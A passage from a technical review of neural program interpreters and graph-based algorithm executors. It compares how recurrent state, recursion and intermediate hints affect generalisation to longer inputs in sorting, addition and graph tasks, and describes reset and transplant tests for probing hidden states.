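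That agreement does not show that the network had learned rule B. If RESET moved the pointers back six places instead of seven, the next sweep would start one place too far to the right, which would also ruin most arrays. Scores alone are not enough to distinguish these faults. Traces of the failed runs could show whether a BSTEP or an LSHIFT was missing, but not what made the network stop.

### Quicksort

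Quicksort picks one element as the pivot, moves the smaller values to its left and the larger ones to its right, then sorts each side the same way. Cai and colleagues trained a non-recursive and a recursive version on four traces from arrays of length 5. The non-recursive version keeps a list in the environment of the segments still to be sorted and works through it in one long loop.

The recursive version sorted every test array, up to length 70. The non-recursive version did much worse on long arrays:

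| Array length | Arrays sorted, out of 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 and 7 | 30 at each length | 100% |
| 11 | 22 | 73.3% |
| 15 | 18 | 60% |
| 20 | 9 | 30% |
| 22 | 6 | 20% |
| 25 and 30 | 1 at each length | 3.3% |
| 70 | 0 | 0% |

This decline is much more gradual than the one in bubble sort, and it starts well beyond the training length. The non-recursive version sorted all 30 arrays of seven elements. The first pass over an array of that length makes six comparisons, and no pass in training made more than four, so the model had not simply memorised the longest loop in its training set.

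One would expect a gradual decline if the error were in the main loop. The number of times that loop runs depends on the array's length and on how evenly the pivots split it. It runs five to nine times on five elements and 11 to 21 times on 11, so some 11-element arrays demand much more of the recurrent state than others. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

### Non-recursive programs that kept working

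In other experiments, programs with the same kind of unconstrained recurrent state worked at every size tested. Cai and colleagues trained recursive and non-recursive versions of an addition program on 200 traces of problems with at most three digits. Both versions then added correctly at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. In one call, the non-recursive ADD carries a single recurrent state through about 10,000 steps on a 5,000-digit problem, compared with about six on the longest training problems.

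Topological sort gave a similar result on more varied inputs. The task is to list the vertices of a directed graph so that every edge points from an earlier vertex to a later one. Cai and colleagues used six training traces, one from a graph with five vertices and five from graphs with seven. Both versions again solved every test graph, up to 120 vertices. The environment made this easier by limiting what the network observed to whether a stack was empty and the colours of two vertices at a time, which marked each as new, in progress or finished. Cai and colleagues hid the vertex numbers because a network trained on small graphs would never have encountered the larger numbers.

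These successes suggest that a long-lived recurrent state does not always make an executor fail on long inputs, and that failure does not depend mainly on how long the state has to last. In Reed and de Freitas's experiments, addition was trained on lengths 1 to 20 and sorting on lengths 2 to 20, with twice as many traces per length for sorting. Addition still worked when ADD's state had to last 150 times as long as in training, but the sweeps of bubble sort went wrong at three times the training length.

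The number of opportunities for error does not alone explain why sorting fails where addition succeeds. On 60 elements, BUBBLESORT, BUBBLE and RESET together take about 7,300 steps, while ADD takes about 6,000 on 3,000 digits. Reed and de Freitas attribute the success of addition to locality, meaning that the pointers bring each column's digits into view and the network can act on those alone, but bubble sort is local in the same sense.

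One possible explanation is that the recurrent state of ADD settles into a repeating cycle. ADD alternates between two calls, and if $h$ returns to nearly the same values after each pair, the network is in almost the same state at the thousandth column as at the third. The state of BUBBLE may instead keep changing slowly during the sweep until it reaches values that never occurred in training. Neither group of researchers published the measurements of $h$ needed to check this.

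With still less training data, the non-recursive versions of both successful tasks failed. When Cai and colleagues trained addition on only five single-digit sums, the recursive version could add long numbers whose columns came from those sums, but the non-recursive version could not. The non-recursive version of topological sort failed when they trained it on a single trace, from one graph with five vertices.

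| Number of vertices | Non-recursive, one trace | Recursive, one trace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 8 and 70 | 0% | 100% |

The non-recursive version failed on 28 of 30 graphs with five vertices, the same size as the training graph, so the failure cannot be due to size alone. With only one trace to imitate, the network could reproduce it by memorising a sequence of steps that would be wrong for most other graphs of any size.

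### Evidence on the cause

Cai and colleagues state as fact in their introduction that errors on longer inputs come from dependencies the network stores in its hidden state. When discussing their results, they call the dependence on length a hypothesis. The more cautious wording is better because their experiments measured accuracy and did not examine the hidden state.

The comparison between recursive and non-recursive programs is strong evidence that the way a program divides its work into calls matters. It is weaker evidence about $h$, because recursion not only limits how long each recurrent state lasts but also changes which calls the network has to predict, where each call ends, and what the network can learn from a trace. A non-recursive loop of seven passes is one long training sequence in which every pass starts from a different $h$. The recursive version splits it into seven short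 sequences that all start with $h$ at zero. Many of these are identical, so a single trace contains the same training example several times.

In topological sort, the recursive and non-recursive traces contain the same elementary actions in the same order. If both versions execute their traces correctly, the environment goes through the same sequence of states, and any information one version can store there for later is also available to the other. The large difference in accuracy after training on one trace must therefore come from the arrangement of the calls, not from the actions or the environment. This arrangement determines when $h$ returns to zero and how the training data divide into sequences.

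In the experiment with six traces, the non-recursive program solved every graph, even though it had the same architecture and long-lived state as before. The long-lived state therefore made the failure possible, but whether it happened depended on the training data.

Even if $h$ was responsible for the failures, it could have caused them in at least three ways. The network might have learned to use a step count, as the length hypothesis implies. It might have memorised a sequence and tracked its position in it. Or it might have learned the right rule for the values of $h$ that occurred in training, but become unreliable once $h$ drifted beyond them. In this last case, the network would have learned nothing about length and would have failed only because it was not trained on those values. All three can end a sweep at the wrong point, so they may produce the same emitted steps.

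Partial recursion resets BUBBLESORT's state after every sweep, which removes the main program's long-lived state, but the sort still failed. This is consistent with the faulty sweeps Reed and de Freitas saw, because BUBBLE and RESET kept their loops. However, those loops would probably have failed anyway, because each training sweep had at most one comparison.

### What tests at the training length could detect

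A comparison with the reference trace would find the wrong steps, but it would not reveal beforehand the dependence that caused them, because that dependence had no effect on inputs where the steps were still right.

The first bubble sort solved all 30 new arrays of length 2, and the non-recursive quicksort solved all 30 at each of lengths 3, 5 and 7, so tests at only those lengths would have revealed no failures. However, 30 successes in 30 tests are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of almost 10%. The same caution applies to the recursive programs' perfect scores when the tests at a single length are considered alone.

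The bubble sort variant failed on three of 30 inputs at length 6 and four of 30 at length 7, both familiar lengths. A tester would have known from these results that the program was unreliable, but not that it would fail almost completely at length 8. In the topological sort trained on one trace, the fault was obvious on the first new graphs of the training size. Testing on new inputs of a familiar size is therefore worthwhile, but it can miss faults that appear only in longer runs.

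### Later program interpreters

The closest later experiment on bubble sort is in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019), by Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues, including Reed and de Freitas. Their system, AlphaNPI, has an LSTM core like the original's and resets $h$ at each call, but it learns without execution traces. It receives a reward of 1 when a program leaves the environment in the required state and 0 otherwise. During training, a tree search simulates possible sequences of calls before choosing one, and the network learns to imitate the search's choices. After training, the network can run with or without the tree search.

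The iterative version was trained on lists of length 2 to 7 and the recursive version on lists of length 2 to 4. Each was then tested on 40 random lists per length.

| List length | Iterative, network alone | Iterative, with planning | Recursive, network alone | Recursive, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 20 | 85% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 60 | 40% | 95% | 35% | 100% |
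| 100 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 100% |

On its own, the recursive network did no better than the iterative one, and at length 100 both sorted only 10% of lists correctly. The recursive version resets $h$ with every recursive call, so its errors are unlikely to come from a state that lasts too long. More likely, the network had learned some individual decisions badly. A longer list requires more decisions and contains more combinations of values, and a single mistake can spoil the sort. Accuracy that falls with length therefore does not prove that an executor is counting steps or that its state is drifting.

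The result does not contradict the perfect scores of Cai and colleagues, because the training was so different. AlphaNPI learned from rewards. It also did not send gradients back through earlier steps, so its recurrent state received less direct training than that of an ordinary NPI. On another task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, its recursive network generalised without planning. After training with two disks, it solved the 12-disk puzzle, which takes at least 4,095 moves, in every test.

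In *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*, Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018) found that a recursive NPI can lose accuracy on old programs when it learns new ones, a failure unrelated to input length. They trained the network to 100% accuracy on one set of programs, froze its core, and taught it a second set. By the time its accuracy on the new programs passed 97%, its accuracy on the old ones had dropped to 3.3% in one setting and 1.7% in another. The likely cause is that learning the new programs required changing the keys the network uses to look up programs. When Reed and de Freitas added their maximum-finding program, they avoided such losses by changing only the new programs' memory entries.

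*Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020) later reported networks for sorting, searching ordered lists and solving a version of the knapsack problem that worked at every input size tested. Training combined imitation of a teacher with reinforcement learning, and the paper attributes much of the success to the design of what the network observes and which operations it can call. This is consistent with the topological sort of Cai and colleagues, where a large graph produced the same few kinds of observations as a small one.

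The most direct evidence about the recurrent state comes from robotics. In *Neural Task Programming*, Xu, Nair and colleagues (2017) trained a program interpreter on execution traces of simulated manipulation tasks. The interpreter receives a demonstration of a task and breaks the task into subprograms, as the NPI does, but its core carries no recurrent state from step to step. They also trained a version with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Both versions have the same hierarchical design, so comparing them avoids the main difficulty with the recursive programs, where the calls and the lifetime of the state change together.

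In the first test, the robot had to stack blocks in arrangements not used in training. Without disturbances, the GRU version succeeded 88.4% of the time and the version without a recurrent state 86.3%. Xu and colleagues then applied a force that could knock down the towers, with a probability of 25% after each block. The GRU version's success rate fell to 42.2%, while the other version's fell to 66.3%. They attribute the difference to the GRU version's greater dependence on earlier events in the run.

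In a second task, the robot sorted objects into containers, and Xu and colleagues raised the number of objects from 4 to 40. The version without a recurrent state stayed above 90%, while the GRU version declined faster as the number grew. The length hypothesis predicts this pattern, and the call structure cannot explain it here. The experiment shows that carrying a state did harm on longer tasks, but Xu and colleagues did not examine what the GRU had stored, so the cause could have been a learned count, a memorised sequence or drift. Removing the recurrent state also works only when a program's next step depends entirely on what the network can currently observe. CARRY, for example, could not run without some record of its earlier steps.

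## Graph executors with and without a carried state

If the hints in CLRS-30 contain each algorithm's entire state, a graph executor should not need a recurrent state. Bohde and colleagues tested this on all 30 algorithms. For each one, they trained networks that received the node vectors from the previous step and otherwise identical networks that did not.

### The two processors

The usual processor receives each node's encoded features together with that node's vector from the previous step:

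$$z_i^{(t)} = [\bar{x}_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}], \qquad \{h_i^{(t)}\} = f_{GNN}\left(\{z_i^{(t)}\}, \{\bar{e}_{ij}^{(t)}\}, \bar{g}^{(t)}\right)$$

The square brackets denote joining two vectors end to end, $\bar{e}_{ij}$ encodes the features of pairs of nodes, and $\bar{g}$ encodes the features of the whole graph. These features include the problem's input and the current hints, which at test time are the network's own predictions from the previous step.

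The version without previous vectors, which Bohde and colleagues call ForgetNet, drops $h_i^{(t-1)}$:

$$\{h_i^{(t)}\} = f_{GNN}\left(\{\bar{x}_i^{(t)}\}, \{\bar{e}_{ij}^{(t)}\}, \bar{g}^{(t)}\right)$$

ForgetNet computes a vector for every node at every step, but it uses the vector only to decode the next hints or the final output and then discards it. Information can therefore pass between steps only through the predicted hints, which the training loss compares with the trace.

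### Whether the hints contain the whole state

Bohde and colleagues claim that the whole benchmark has the Markov property, but they work through only one example, insertion sort. Its hints give the current order of the list, the most recently inserted element and the position of the iterator, which together with the input determine the next step. The researchers expect an executor that also reads its vectors from earlier steps to fit noise in them, which then causes errors on larger inputs.

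Veličković and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, say more cautiously that they made every effort to make each hint predictable from the previous one with a single round of messages. They also made algorithms break ties between nodes by taking the one with the lower position. These design choices don't prove that every algorithm's hints meet the goal. The hints could determine the next step in principle even if a network couldn't work it out in one round of messages.

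ForgetNet's scores partly test whether the hints determine the next step. It scored 97% on depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it can before backing up. A single round of messages is very unlikely to produce the whole search tree from the input, so a network without memory could hardly do this well if the hints often left the next step open. Good scores on sorting are weaker evidence, because a network might find the sorted order directly from the input in its last step. Poor scores are not much evidence either way. ForgetNet scored only 1.6% on quickselect, which finds the element of a given rank, but the network with a recurrent state scored 1.5%, so missing history is not the obvious explanation.

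The property is therefore plausible for much of the benchmark, but nobody has confirmed it for the tasks on which every version does badly.

### Results on the 30 algorithms

Bohde and colleagues trained each network for 10,000 steps on inputs of up to 16 nodes and tested it on inputs of 64 nodes. They ran each model ten times on each task, with one set of hyperparameters and no teacher forcing. The scores are micro-F1, which for pointer outputs equals the share of pointers the network predicts correctly. The table includes a third model, G-ForgetNet, which can use its previous vectors but is penalized for doing so.

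| Task | With recurrent state | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.33% | 97.12% | 74.31% |
| Insertion sort | 70.62% | 95.19% | 98.40% |
| Quicksort | 47.86% | 61.92% | 73.28% |
| Bubble sort | 61.93% | 75.12% | 83.19% |
| Binary search | 62.79% | 74.41% | 85.96% |
| Topological sort | 84.67% | 92.63% | 99.92% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.45% | 99.32% | 99.96% |
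| Articulation points | 95.01% | 90.16% | 97.97% |
| Naive string matching | 80.32% | 62.22% | 97.02% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.00% | 38.14% | 56.32% |

ForgetNet did better than the network with a recurrent state on 23 of the 30 tasks. Across all 30, the network with a recurrent state averaged 73.2%. Bohde and colleagues report an average of 78.98% for ForgetNet, although the individual scores they print average 78.6%. Depth-first search alone accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement, so the typical gain is much smaller than the gain on that task.

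Of the seven losses, the ones on breadth-first search, heapsort and Jarvis's march (a convex hull algorithm) are at most slightly more than a point. The loss is about two points on Kruskal's algorithm and about five on finding articulation points, which are nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph. The large losses are on naive string matching and the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes.

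This is cleaner evidence about the recurrent state than the comparison of recursive and non-recursive NPIs, because both networks imitate the same steps in the same order. On most of these algorithms, the network generalised worse when it was given its vectors from earlier steps. We can't tell from this experiment what those vectors contained, because ForgetNet was trained separately, not made by erasing the original network's memory.

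The benefit also depends on how the network is trained. When Bohde and colleagues trained one processor on all 30 algorithms together, ForgetNet did better on 20 of them and averaged 76.9%, against 73.3% for the version with a recurrent state. But its large gain on depth-first search almost disappeared, with ForgetNet scoring 38.5% and the recurrent version 36.4%. On Bellman-Ford, where ForgetNet had been slightly ahead, it scored 76.4%, against 87.2% for the recurrent version.

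### Why training without the state is harder

Early in training, ForgetNet's predicted hints are mostly wrong. This does not affect the first step, where the network predicts the first hint from the exact input. At the second step, however, it predicts the next hint from its own faulty version of the first, while the target is still the correct second hint. The processor is therefore trained on an input and a target that do not match, and the mismatch grows with every further step.

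A network with a recurrent state can avoid this because the node vectors from the first step bypass the decoder and go into the second, so they can preserve useful information even when the decoded hint is wrong. Bohde and colleagues add that this direct path resembles a residual connection, a shortcut between layers that helps gradients travel back through a deep network. In ForgetNet, gradients have to pass through the predicted hints instead.

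The training curves support this account. On Floyd-Warshall, ForgetNet's training loss started and ended higher, and the gap was widest late in training. Its poor test score was therefore at least partly a failure to learn the training data, which is a different problem from fitting that data perfectly and failing on larger inputs.

### G-ForgetNet's gate

G-ForgetNet keeps the direct path for training and then tries to close it. Each node has a gate $\gamma_i$, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the previous vector before it enters the processor:

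$$z_i^{(t)} = [\bar{x}_i^{(t)}, \gamma_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t-1)}], \qquad \gamma_i^{(t)} = \sigma\left(\text{MLP}\left([\bar{x}_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}]\right)\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and the MLP is a small feedforward network. The loss at each step adds a charge for open gates to the usual error on the hints:

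$$\text{Loss}^{(t)} = \mathcal{L}\left(\hat{y}^{(t)}, y^{(t)}\right) + \lambda \sum_i \left\|\gamma_i^{(t)}\right\|$$

Bohde and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each algorithm, so that the penalty made up about half the total loss after 6,000 of the 10,000 training steps. They intended the network to learn the algorithm first and then learn to execute it without its history.

G-ForgetNet averaged 82.89%, doing better than the network with an ungated state on all 30 tasks and better than ForgetNet on 26. The main exception was depth-first search, where having the old vectors available during training lowered the score by 23 points, even though the penalty discouraged the network from using them. Early in training, the network may have learned a solution that relied on history and that later training could not fully undo, although Bohde and colleagues do not investigate this.

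They also measured how much of the recurrent state reached the processor. During training on Floyd-Warshall, they recorded the length of the vector $\gamma_i \odot h_i$, scaled for its number of units and averaged over nodes and steps. This length shrank almost to zero, while in the network without a gate it stayed large and fairly constant. G-ForgetNet showed a similar decline on activity selection, bridges, binary search and topological sort.

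On Floyd-Warshall, the network that had almost stopped carrying its hidden state between steps did slightly better than the one that kept carrying it, and the network that never had a carried state did much worse. This suggests that the recurrent state helps a network learn the algorithm but is mostly unnecessary for running it afterwards.

Bohde and colleagues measured the vector's magnitude on the validation inputs, which have 16 nodes, but the gate computes its value from the current input and could open again on a 64-node graph. A small vector can also still carry information if the next layer has large weights. Setting the vector to exactly zero during the 64-node tests would show whether G-ForgetNet still depends on it. The large vector in the ungated network does not prove their suggestion that the network was fitting historical noise, because the processor might give that vector little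 weight.

The penalty seems to matter. With the gate alone, the average was 79.31%, and on Floyd-Warshall the state stayed roughly the same size throughout training. Scores on seven tasks were higher without the penalty, six of them by less than two points. On the seventh, finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another), the score was 59.8% without the penalty and 53.5% with it.

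### The same change in breadth-first search

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi included a network much like ForgetNet in their breadth-first search experiment. This network set its recurrent state to zero before every step, in both training and testing. Six of the 23 networks with a recurrent state failed on deep, dense graphs, while all 23 networks without one gave perfect answers on the same graphs.

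Removing the recurrent state did not eliminate all errors. On shallower random graphs of 800 nodes, where some nodes have far more neighbours than any in training, the networks without a recurrent state identified 69% of the search tree's parent nodes correctly, compared with 58% for those with one. Both groups received each node's number of neighbours as an input, which breadth-first search does not need. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained the networks without that input, all 23 with a recurrent state were exact on every test graph, including the deep ones.

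The recurrent state did no visible harm once the misleading input was gone. Removing the state is one way to prevent this failure, but the experiment gives no reason to think a network with a recurrent state must fail.

### Early answers in insertion sort

The insertion-sort model that Mylonas and Spyropoulos examined barely learned its hints. In a run on 16 elements, its accuracy on one representative hint was low at all 15 transitions.

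Mylonas and Spyropoulos then looked for the sorted list inside the network. The model's decoder turns node vectors into the final output and is normally applied only after the last step. They applied it after every step, without changing the run itself, and counted how many of 64 test sequences it decoded as fully sorted. The count rose from 5 after step 2 to 32 after step 4 and 52 after step 10, whereas 59 of the 64 reference runs lasted until step 15.

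Using the existing decoder was a sensible precaution because it had learned only to decode finished runs. A decoder trained on the intermediate vectors might have learned to do some of the sorting itself. The count was also strict, since a single wrong pointer would have disqualified a sequence.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call the pattern "rush-to-output" and regard it as a form of shortcut learning. They caution that the decoder is being applied at steps where the model never normally uses it, that the model does not stop early, and that an early answer does not identify the method that produced it.

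The losses they plot cover 1,000 optimisation steps, a tenth of what the benchmark's designers used, so the hint error might have fallen with longer training. They also did not repeat the test on a network without a recurrent state. If the node vectors carried the shortcut from step to step, one would expect ForgetNet's large improvement on insertion sort, but no experiment has connected the two results.

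### An insertion sort with nothing hidden between steps

Mylonas and Spyropoulos responded by building an executor that cannot carry arbitrary vectors. It arranges the list as a chain in which each node exchanges messages with its neighbours. A node passes on only its number and one of six labels, which the network stores as four binary digits. The labels mark the two elements being compared, the element being inserted, the next element in line, an element with two of these roles, and elements with no current role.

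At each step, a learned gate controls whether two neighbours exchange their numbers. The network computes a new vector for each node, converts it into a four-digit label and discards the vector. A node further along the chain has no local information that the current insertion has finished, so an additional "virtual" node collects information from every link in the chain and sends a summary to all the other nodes.

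This design makes teacher forcing more effective because the trace contains the correct value of everything that one step passes to the next. Mylonas and Spyropoulos could therefore train each transition from correct values, without errors from earlier steps.

After training on lists of 16 elements, the executor ran on its own predictions and sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 elements, with all labels correct. A random list of 128 elements needs about 4,060 exchanges between neighbours on average, against 60 for a list of 16, so the runs on 128 elements were far longer than the training runs. Mylonas and Spyropoulos report these results as percentages and don't give the number of test lists or training runs.

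The virtual node was also trained to predict whether the current insertion continued or ended. Without that target, the executor sorted none of the test lists, even at the training length, although the information it needed was available and its labels and numbers still had their own targets.

The comparison with the standard model also changes several things at once. The new executor receives the result of each comparison as an input, and its trace includes the individual comparisons that the CLRS hints leave out. The chain blocks most shortcuts, since a number can move only one place per step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge that the executor is reliable because they built in a great deal of knowledge about insertion sort.

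### Whether an early answer is a fault

In the CLRS version of sorting, the output is a pointer from each element to the one before it in sorted order. Every node can exchange messages with every other, so each element only has to find the largest value smaller than its own. In principle, all elements can do this at once in a single round of messages. This would correctly sort lists of any length, and for this kind of network it would be faster than inserting elements one by one.

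In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) argue against hints in general because a reference program written for one processor may force a parallel network to work sequentially unnecessarily. They compared networks trained on insertion sort with and without hints, measuring how many of the final pointers were in place after each step on lists of 64 elements. Without hints, nearly all were in place after the first few steps. With hints, the pointers changed more sequentially, but the network had not learned how its intermediate pointers related to its final ones. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may have treated the hints as a separate task.

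Their accuracy figures are evidence that a parallel method can work well. On lists of 64 elements, the network without hints predicted 90.7% of the pointers correctly, while a standard network trained on insertion-sort hints predicted 75.3%. They then added a training term that rewards similar node vectors for lists whose elements are in the same relative order, since any comparison sort treats such lists alike. Accuracy rose to 98.7%.

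An early answer is therefore not a problem for someone who wants sorted lists, as long as the method also works on longer lists. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested for early answers only at length 16, so their test cannot show whether their model's method works on longer lists. An early answer is a problem for someone who uses the hints as a record of how the network reached its answer, because that record is then wrong even when the list is right. The premature marks in breadth-first search are different, because marking a node as reached too soon is itself a wrong step and can lead to a wrong parent in the final answer.

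### Whether hints help at all

The designers of CLRS-30 considered hints fundamental to progress, partly because a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the algorithm that produced them. But *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) compared models with and without hints and reported that hints mostly lowered accuracy outside the training distribution.

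Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that earlier networks without hints did worse partly because removing the hints had also removed the loop that feeds predictions back at the next step. They kept the loop but gave it no targets, so the network could learn what to pass on. They also removed the numbering of nodes from tasks whose answer does not depend on it. The resulting network did better than the standard network with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of the 14 were sorting tasks, which become the same task without hints, so counting them once gives 11 of 15.

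A better use of hints could reverse the result. The same comparison included Hint-ReLIC, which uses hints to find changes to an input that don't affect a given step, and trains the network to ignore those changes. Before the additional training term for sorting was added, Hint-ReLIC did better than the new network without hints on 14 of the 17 tasks for which both had scores.

Work from 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for training without hints. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) describes a network that keeps a vector for every pair of nodes rather than for every node. Removing hints improved its results on most CLRS-30 tasks and on larger problems, up to 256 nodes. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that FloydNet averages 94.81% without hints and 96.64% when ten of the 30 scores come from runs with hints. The same paper reports an average of 97.04% for its own networks, trained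 without hints, and 97.20% for a single network trained on all 30 tasks.

Other researchers still improve their results by training on hints more intensively. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* adds a second task, in which the network recovers the current hints from their encoded form. Together with a stronger encoder and a method that hides some of the hints, this raised the average on CLRS-30 from 83.63% to 88.41%. These scores are lower than the best ones without hints, but the networks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of hints.

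The results without hints also count against a simple version of the worry about recurrent state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network passes vectors from step to step and is trained without correct intermediate values, yet it often generalises better than a network trained with them.

Depth-first search is the clearest case in which hints seem to help, and the recurrent state makes a large difference there. With hints and a recurrent state, Bohde and colleagues' network scored 30%, while ForgetNet, which had to pass everything through the hints, scored 97%. The networks in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, which are more recent and much stronger on average, reached only 73% without hints. Plausibly, hints constrain the computation when the network has no other way to carry information forward, and otherwise they may be little more than extra predictions. But ForgetNet scored only 38.5% on the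 same task after training on all 30 algorithms, so removing the recurrent state is not always enough.

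## Tests that examine the recurrent state directly

A learned step count, a memorised sequence or a drifting state could each explain the failed sorting runs, and telling them apart requires examining or changing the hidden state directly. This is simple in an NPI because Reed and de Freitas's interpreter keeps a waiting caller's hidden state on a stack, where a tester can replace it before the caller resumes. However, no one appears to have published a study that resets or transplants an NPI's hidden state, so the experimental evidence comes from other recurrent networks.

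A related problem arises in driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that a consistent written trace is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to have produced the action, because the model may have computed the action without using the text. Showing that the reasoning produced the action requires an intervention, such as changing one step and checking whether the action changes. In an NPI, the emitted steps do produce the result, so an intervention has to target whatever produces the steps.

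### Comparing steps with the same observation

A tester can start by searching unmodified runs for two steps that have the same program, arguments and observation but different outputs. An NPI computes its output from those inputs and $h$ alone, so the difference must come from $h$. This happens on every correct run of CARRY, but it is a fault in a program whose next step should depend only on the observation.

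This reasoning applies to the bubble sort variant of Cai and colleagues. The network received four yes-or-no answers and sorted every array of up to five elements but almost none of eight. Until its first mistake on a long array, it should receive only combinations of answers that also occur on short arrays. If its steps on the short arrays were right, not just its final answers, the first mistake must come from a difference in $h$. That is stronger evidence against the recurrent state than the accuracy scores alone, but it doesn't show whether $h$ held a count or had drifted.

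### Resetting the state

A reset test sets the whole recurrent state to zero partway through a call in which the observation is enough to determine the next step, then lets the call continue. The executor should emit the same steps as it would without the reset if it relies on visible information, but may not if it relies on its history. In an LSTM, the tester has to clear both the cell and the hidden vector, since either can carry information forward.

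CARRY is a useful check that the procedure works, because CARRY needs the recurrent state. After its first move, the core receives the same input as at the start. With $h$ at zero, it therefore repeats the first computation and moves the carry pointer left a second time, which puts the carry in the wrong column. This failure does not indicate a flaw in the network.

The table shows how resetting or transplanting the recurrent state would affect behavior under the two invented rules. Rule A returns only at the end marker, and rule B also returns after six calls.

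| Array and intervention | BSTEP calls, rule A | BSTEP calls, rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 elements, no change | 6 | 6 |
| 7 elements, reset after 4 calls | 6 | 6 |
| 10 elements, no change | 9 | 6 |
| 10 elements, reset after 4 calls | 9 | 9 |
| 14 elements, reset after 4 calls | 13 | 10 |
| 5 elements, no change | 4 | 4 |
| 5 elements; after 1 call, insert the state from after 5 calls on 7 elements | 4 | 2 |
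| 5 elements; after 1 call, insert the state from after 6 calls on 10 elements | 4 | 1 |

On arrays of seven elements or fewer, a reset never exposes rule B, because lowering the count only moves the network further from its limit. On ten elements, a reset repairs the run. Resets are therefore poor at predicting this kind of failure but good at explaining one that has already occurred, since a premature return that disappears when $h$ is cleared must have depended on $h$.

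The real BUBBLE starts by moving a pointer, and the network may use $h$ to record that it has done so. If a tester resets $h$ to zeros in the middle of the array, the network might repeat that move, which would look like a failure even though the network was not counting anything. The tester can avoid this by instead setting $h$ to its value just after the first move of a fresh call.

Resetting the recurrent state shows what one particular trained network depends on, unlike training a network without a recurrent state, as Bohde and colleagues did with ForgetNet.

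### Transplanting a state

In a transplant, the tester takes the recurrent state from one run and inserts it into another at a step with the same program, arguments and observation. The two runs should differ in length or in the number of steps taken so far. If the network relies only on these visible inputs, the second run should continue as it would have without the transplant.

The last two rows of the table show why a transplant can reveal more than a reset. A state from late in a seven-element sweep makes rule B stop a five-element sweep after two calls, although the network handles both arrays correctly without a transplant. With donors and recipients of at most seven elements, transplants can expose any limit of up to ten calls, but not a limit of fifty.

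The first step after the transplant must be the donor's next step, because the core now receives exactly what it received in the donor run. When the state moves from the seven-element run to the five-element run, that step is another BSTEP under both rules, and the fault appears one step later. A tester who checks only the first step would miss the fault, so the run has to continue to the end of the call.

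Replacing the whole state is equivalent to giving the core the donor's earlier observations followed by the recipient's later ones. In a sweep of bubble sort, those observations belong to a real array that joins the elements the donor run had already passed to those the recipient run has not yet reached. The tester could run the network on that array instead. Transplants are therefore useful mainly when longer inputs are hard to produce, or when the tester wants to show that the state alone, with everything visible held fixed, changes what the network does.

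These tests can also help to separate the possible causes. If the network is counting, inserting a state that is $k$ steps older should make its premature return happen $k$ steps earlier, whatever digits it has read. If the size of the shift varies with the digits, an irregular drift is more likely. A drift that grows by the same amount at every step is effectively a count, so no test of behaviour will distinguish the two.

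Donor and recipient must have the same weights, because further training can change how a network uses the same vector. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues study this mismatch between state and weights, which they call recurrent state staleness, in networks whose weights change during distributed training.

### Transplants in networks that count

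Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, ran transplant tests on LSTMs and GRUs. Each network read between 1 and 20 demonstration symbols and then a trigger, and had to produce the same number of response symbols followed by an end symbol. A recurrent network can do this only by carrying the count in its state. Before the tests, the networks solved more than 99% of the trials.

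Replacing the entire state would have transferred everything at once, so Grant and colleagues tried to move the count by itself. Their method learns a rotation $Q$ of the state vector that gathers the count into a few coordinates. It takes those coordinates from a source run, puts them into a target run and rotates the result back:

$$h^{v} = Q^{-1}\left((I - D)\,Q h^{trg} + D\,Q h^{src}\right)$$

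Here $D$ selects the coordinates to exchange. The rotation was trained on 10,000 transplants and tested on new ones. A trial succeeded only if, after the transplant, the network emitted exactly the number of symbols the inserted count required.

In networks whose demonstration and response symbols differed, the transplant results matched a program that counts up during the demonstration and down during the response better than one that keeps two separate counts. The transplants became gradually less successful as the numbers grew and as the gap between the source and target counts widened, so the networks' count behaved more like a quantity on a continuous scale than an exact integer.

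The rotation worked poorly for GRUs when both phases used the same symbol. When Grant and colleagues allowed a more flexible linear map, success rose above 95% for both the one-count and two-count programs. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a flexible map can extract either description from the same state. A high success rate therefore shows that the tester can control the network through that description, but not that the network uses that program rather than a related one. The flexible map worked less well for another candidate program, with success rates of only 72.2% in GRUs trained with different symbols and 89.4% in those trained with the same symbol.

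They also replaced whole states in small transformers, which can look back at all the earlier symbols. In 96.4% of trials, the transformer continued as it would have without the change, because it recomputed the answer from the visible symbols. An NPI that followed rule A should respond to a transplant in the same way.

### Probing for a count or an answer

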